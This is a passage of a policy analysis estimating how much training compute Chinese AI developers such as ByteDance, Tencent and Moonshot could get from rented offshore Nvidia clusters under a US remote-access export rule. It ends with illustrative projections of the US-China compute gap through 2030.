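Tencent leases about 100,000 chips from Oracle, but they are in several data centers. If they are all H100s and Tencent could use them as one cluster, they could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, slightly more than ByteDance's cluster could. If Oracle has divided them equally among five sites, each site could perform only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

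Combining the sites is difficult because their chips have to exchange results often. For example, two sites with 18,000 Blackwell chips each might train a model with one trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so at 40% utilization each site could process 30 million tokens a second. If each site's share of a batch were 30 million tokens, it would have new results to exchange every second.

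At two bytes per parameter, those results fill two terabytes. Sending them over a connection of one terabit per second, which is very fast for a link between cities, would take 16 seconds, and the chips would be idle for that long after each second of computation.

The developer can reduce the waiting by exchanging results less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips takes about 500 training steps on its own before combining its results with the others'. In the example above, the sites would compute for 500 seconds and then wait for 16, losing 3% of their time. Over a slower link of 100 gigabits per second, they would wait 160 seconds and lose about a quarter of their time.

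DeepMind found little loss of quality in its experiments, but the largest model it tested had 400 million parameters, and the one in this example has 2,500 times as many. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, a leading model, across several data centers, though it owned the chips, the buildings and much of the network between them. Tencent has a better chance of doing something similar with Oracle than with several unrelated operators.

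Distance is a smaller problem. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber, which hardly matters if the sites exchange results every eight minutes. A developer could in principle combine clusters in Malaysia and Norway if it could rent a fast enough link.

### What would a larger run need?

To perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, a Chinese developer would need about 320,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. That is nine times as many Blackwell chips as ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. If the site matched Colossus 2's power and cost per H100-equivalent, it would need about 680 megawatts and cost about $26 billion.

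One such site would need almost 50% more than Malaysia's total data center capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts capacity in the Asia-Pacific region outside China at about 15 gigawatts by the end of 2026, compared with more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States.

ByteDance has reportedly agreed to rent 838 megawatts from DayOne. That would be enough power for a frontier-scale run if it were all in one place, but it is spread over three countries and meant for other work. The another 500 megawatts in Malaysia covered by Aolani's letters of intent come closer to what a single large run would require. Even before the new rule, those plans depended on getting hundreds of thousands of chips.

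Money is another obstacle. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. ByteDance and Tencent can pay for large clusters with income from advertising and games, but a company like Moonshot depends much more on investors.

### Would a developer trust its best model to a foreign site?

Moonshot apparently carried out such a run abroad. According to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information, the vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centers outside China, and they were vital to training Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

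Kratsios considered this a breach of US export rules. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring GB300 servers, which would have required a license. But renting chips in Thailand generally did not require one in July 2026, so the legal case depends on how Moonshot got access. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

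Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot's planned K4 model would be significantly larger than K3 and that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for it. Moonshot also looked at data centers in Europe, mainly for inference, but it also had some questions about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

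The remote-access rule then interrupted Moonshot's plans. Within days of the rule's announcement, the company dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the prices Indosat and Aolani faced, that sum would buy roughly 2,200 to 3,500 chips. The cluster would have been at most about a tenth the size of ByteDance's, but still far above the new limit.

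#### The risk of losing the chips

A developer that loses access partway through a run need not lose its work if it has regularly saved the parameters, along with the other numbers needed to resume training, and copied them to China. For a model with one trillion parameters, this data might take up about 12 terabytes, which a dedicated one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over a day.

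But the developer would still need somewhere to continue the run. If it had no similar Nvidia cluster at home, it would have to switch to Huawei chips, which need different software. Blablová and Rahman describe that software as buggy and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Moving a half-finished run could delay it by weeks or months even if no data were lost.

The rule gives existing services 90 days, which is also the length of the run in the central example. A developer that started on 19 November 2026 could just about finish by 17 February 2027. A longer run would depend on the operator getting a license. Operators in Malaysia also need licenses to import replacement chips, so a large cluster could gradually lose capacity even if nobody disconnected it.

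#### Who else can copy the model?

During training, the model's parameters are on machines that someone else owns. The operator's technicians have physical access to those machines, and a government could try to force the operator to hand over the data. Confidential computing can reduce this risk, but the developer has to trust that the chips and software protect the data as promised.

The risk of theft matters more to some companies than to others. Moonshot publishes the parameters of its Kimi models, so a thief would gain only a few months' head start. ByteDance would lose more if someone stole a closed model that it sells to businesses. It could save its most valuable data and methods for a later stage of training in China, though this would not protect everything it had learned about the earlier stages.

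Using servers inside China is less legally secure than it might seem. According to documents described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside the country. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covered only 256 chips, too few to replace the company's offshore clusters.

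### DeepSeek and the case for staying home

DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer that reportedly trains its models in China. Its V3 model needed only about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips for roughly two months, so DeepSeek could train it without renting abroad. A company with enough Nvidia chips of its own in China also avoids the risk of a foreign provider cutting off its access, and it doesn't have to send data across the border.

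DeepSeek's newer plans suggest that Chinese chips have not yet replaced Nvidia's for training. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would supply around 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster.

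Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 through 2024 used Western hardware for training. Huawei introduced its chip software in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia, and has had to send engineers to help large customers adapt their programs. Meituan's claim suggests that this is changing, but one run doesn't show that training on Chinese chips is now routine.

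Beijing was already pressing companies to use more Chinese chips, and according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites, it has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to be seen moving its most important model to American chips in Malaysia. The same pressure gives developers a reason to do at least some training on Huawei chips, even if it takes longer.

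Training in China is therefore attractive for a developer that already has good chips or can accept a smaller run. ByteDance has options both in China and abroad, with a possible large Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia and its foreign leases. Moonshot seems to have had much less choice.

### Three policies to 2030

The gap in 2030 depends on US policy and on how quickly everyone adds chips. The estimates below are illustrative calculations, not forecasts. They assume that the largest US site has 1.11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and grows 2.5-fold a year. The world's quarterly additions of AI computing power have grown at that rate since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

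By the end of 2030, the US site would be 39 times larger, with about 43 million H100-equivalents. Using all of it for 90 days at 40% utilization, a US developer could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations. The Chinese cases use the same duration and utilization:

- **Rule enforced:** BIS keeps the limit at 12 million TPP and refuses licenses for larger training clusters.
- **Licenses granted freely:** BIS approves almost every application, but paperwork and nervous lenders delay expansion by a year. The largest offshore cluster starts at 90,000 H100-equivalents and then grows 2.5-fold a year for three years.
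- **Rule withdrawn:** The same cluster grows 2.5-fold a year for all four years.

| Policy | Largest offshore cluster, end of 2030 | 90-day run | US run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule enforced | 760 H100-equivalents | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 57,000 times |
| Licenses granted freely | 1.4 million | 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 31 times |
| Rule withdrawn | 3.5 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 12 times |

Even without the rule, offshore access would not allow a frontier-scale run under these assumptions. The Chinese cluster starts at about a twelfth the size of Colossus 2 and stays at that ratio because both grow at the same rate. To catch up by the end of 2030, it would have to grow more than 4.6-fold every year while Colossus 2 grew 2.5-fold. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, even the 3.5 million H100-equivalents in the last row would cost about $113 billion, although chips will probably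 become much cheaper for the same performance.

The growth rate affects the size of the runs far more than it affects the gap between them. If both sides' clusters only doubled each year, the US run and the run without the rule would each be about 60% smaller, but the US run would still be 12 times larger than the other.

An enforced rule would push the largest Chinese runs back to China. If the Ulanqab site reaches its projected 388,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and then doubles three times by the end of 2030, it would have 3.1 million, enough for a run of about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilization. The US run would be 19 times larger than that, so the loss from having no offshore cluster would be much smaller than the table suggests.

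That projection for China may be too optimistic, since it implies a single site with more than three times the computing power of all the 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory chips, and would reach only about 11% that year even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China makes.

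Published forecasts for the American side vary widely. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, close to the 1.3 × 10²⁹ in this calculation. In late 2025 it projected that the largest run in two years' time could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is also consistent with this calculation. But extending Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth rate from Grok 4 to the end of 2030 gives more than 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, much faster than the growth assumed here. If that pace continued, the Chinese cluster would fall further behind.

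A run of 10²⁶ FLOP will be ordinary by then. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will have been trained with more compute than that by early 2030. The offshore cluster in the table could complete such a run in less than a day with the rule withdrawn, or in about two days with licenses granted freely.

Direct chip sales could matter as much as rentals. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would equal about as many H100-equivalents as the largest offshore cluster would have in 2030 without the rule, and no foreign operator could cut off Chinese developers' access to them. Sales on that scale now look unlikely, because Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, Parekh reports.
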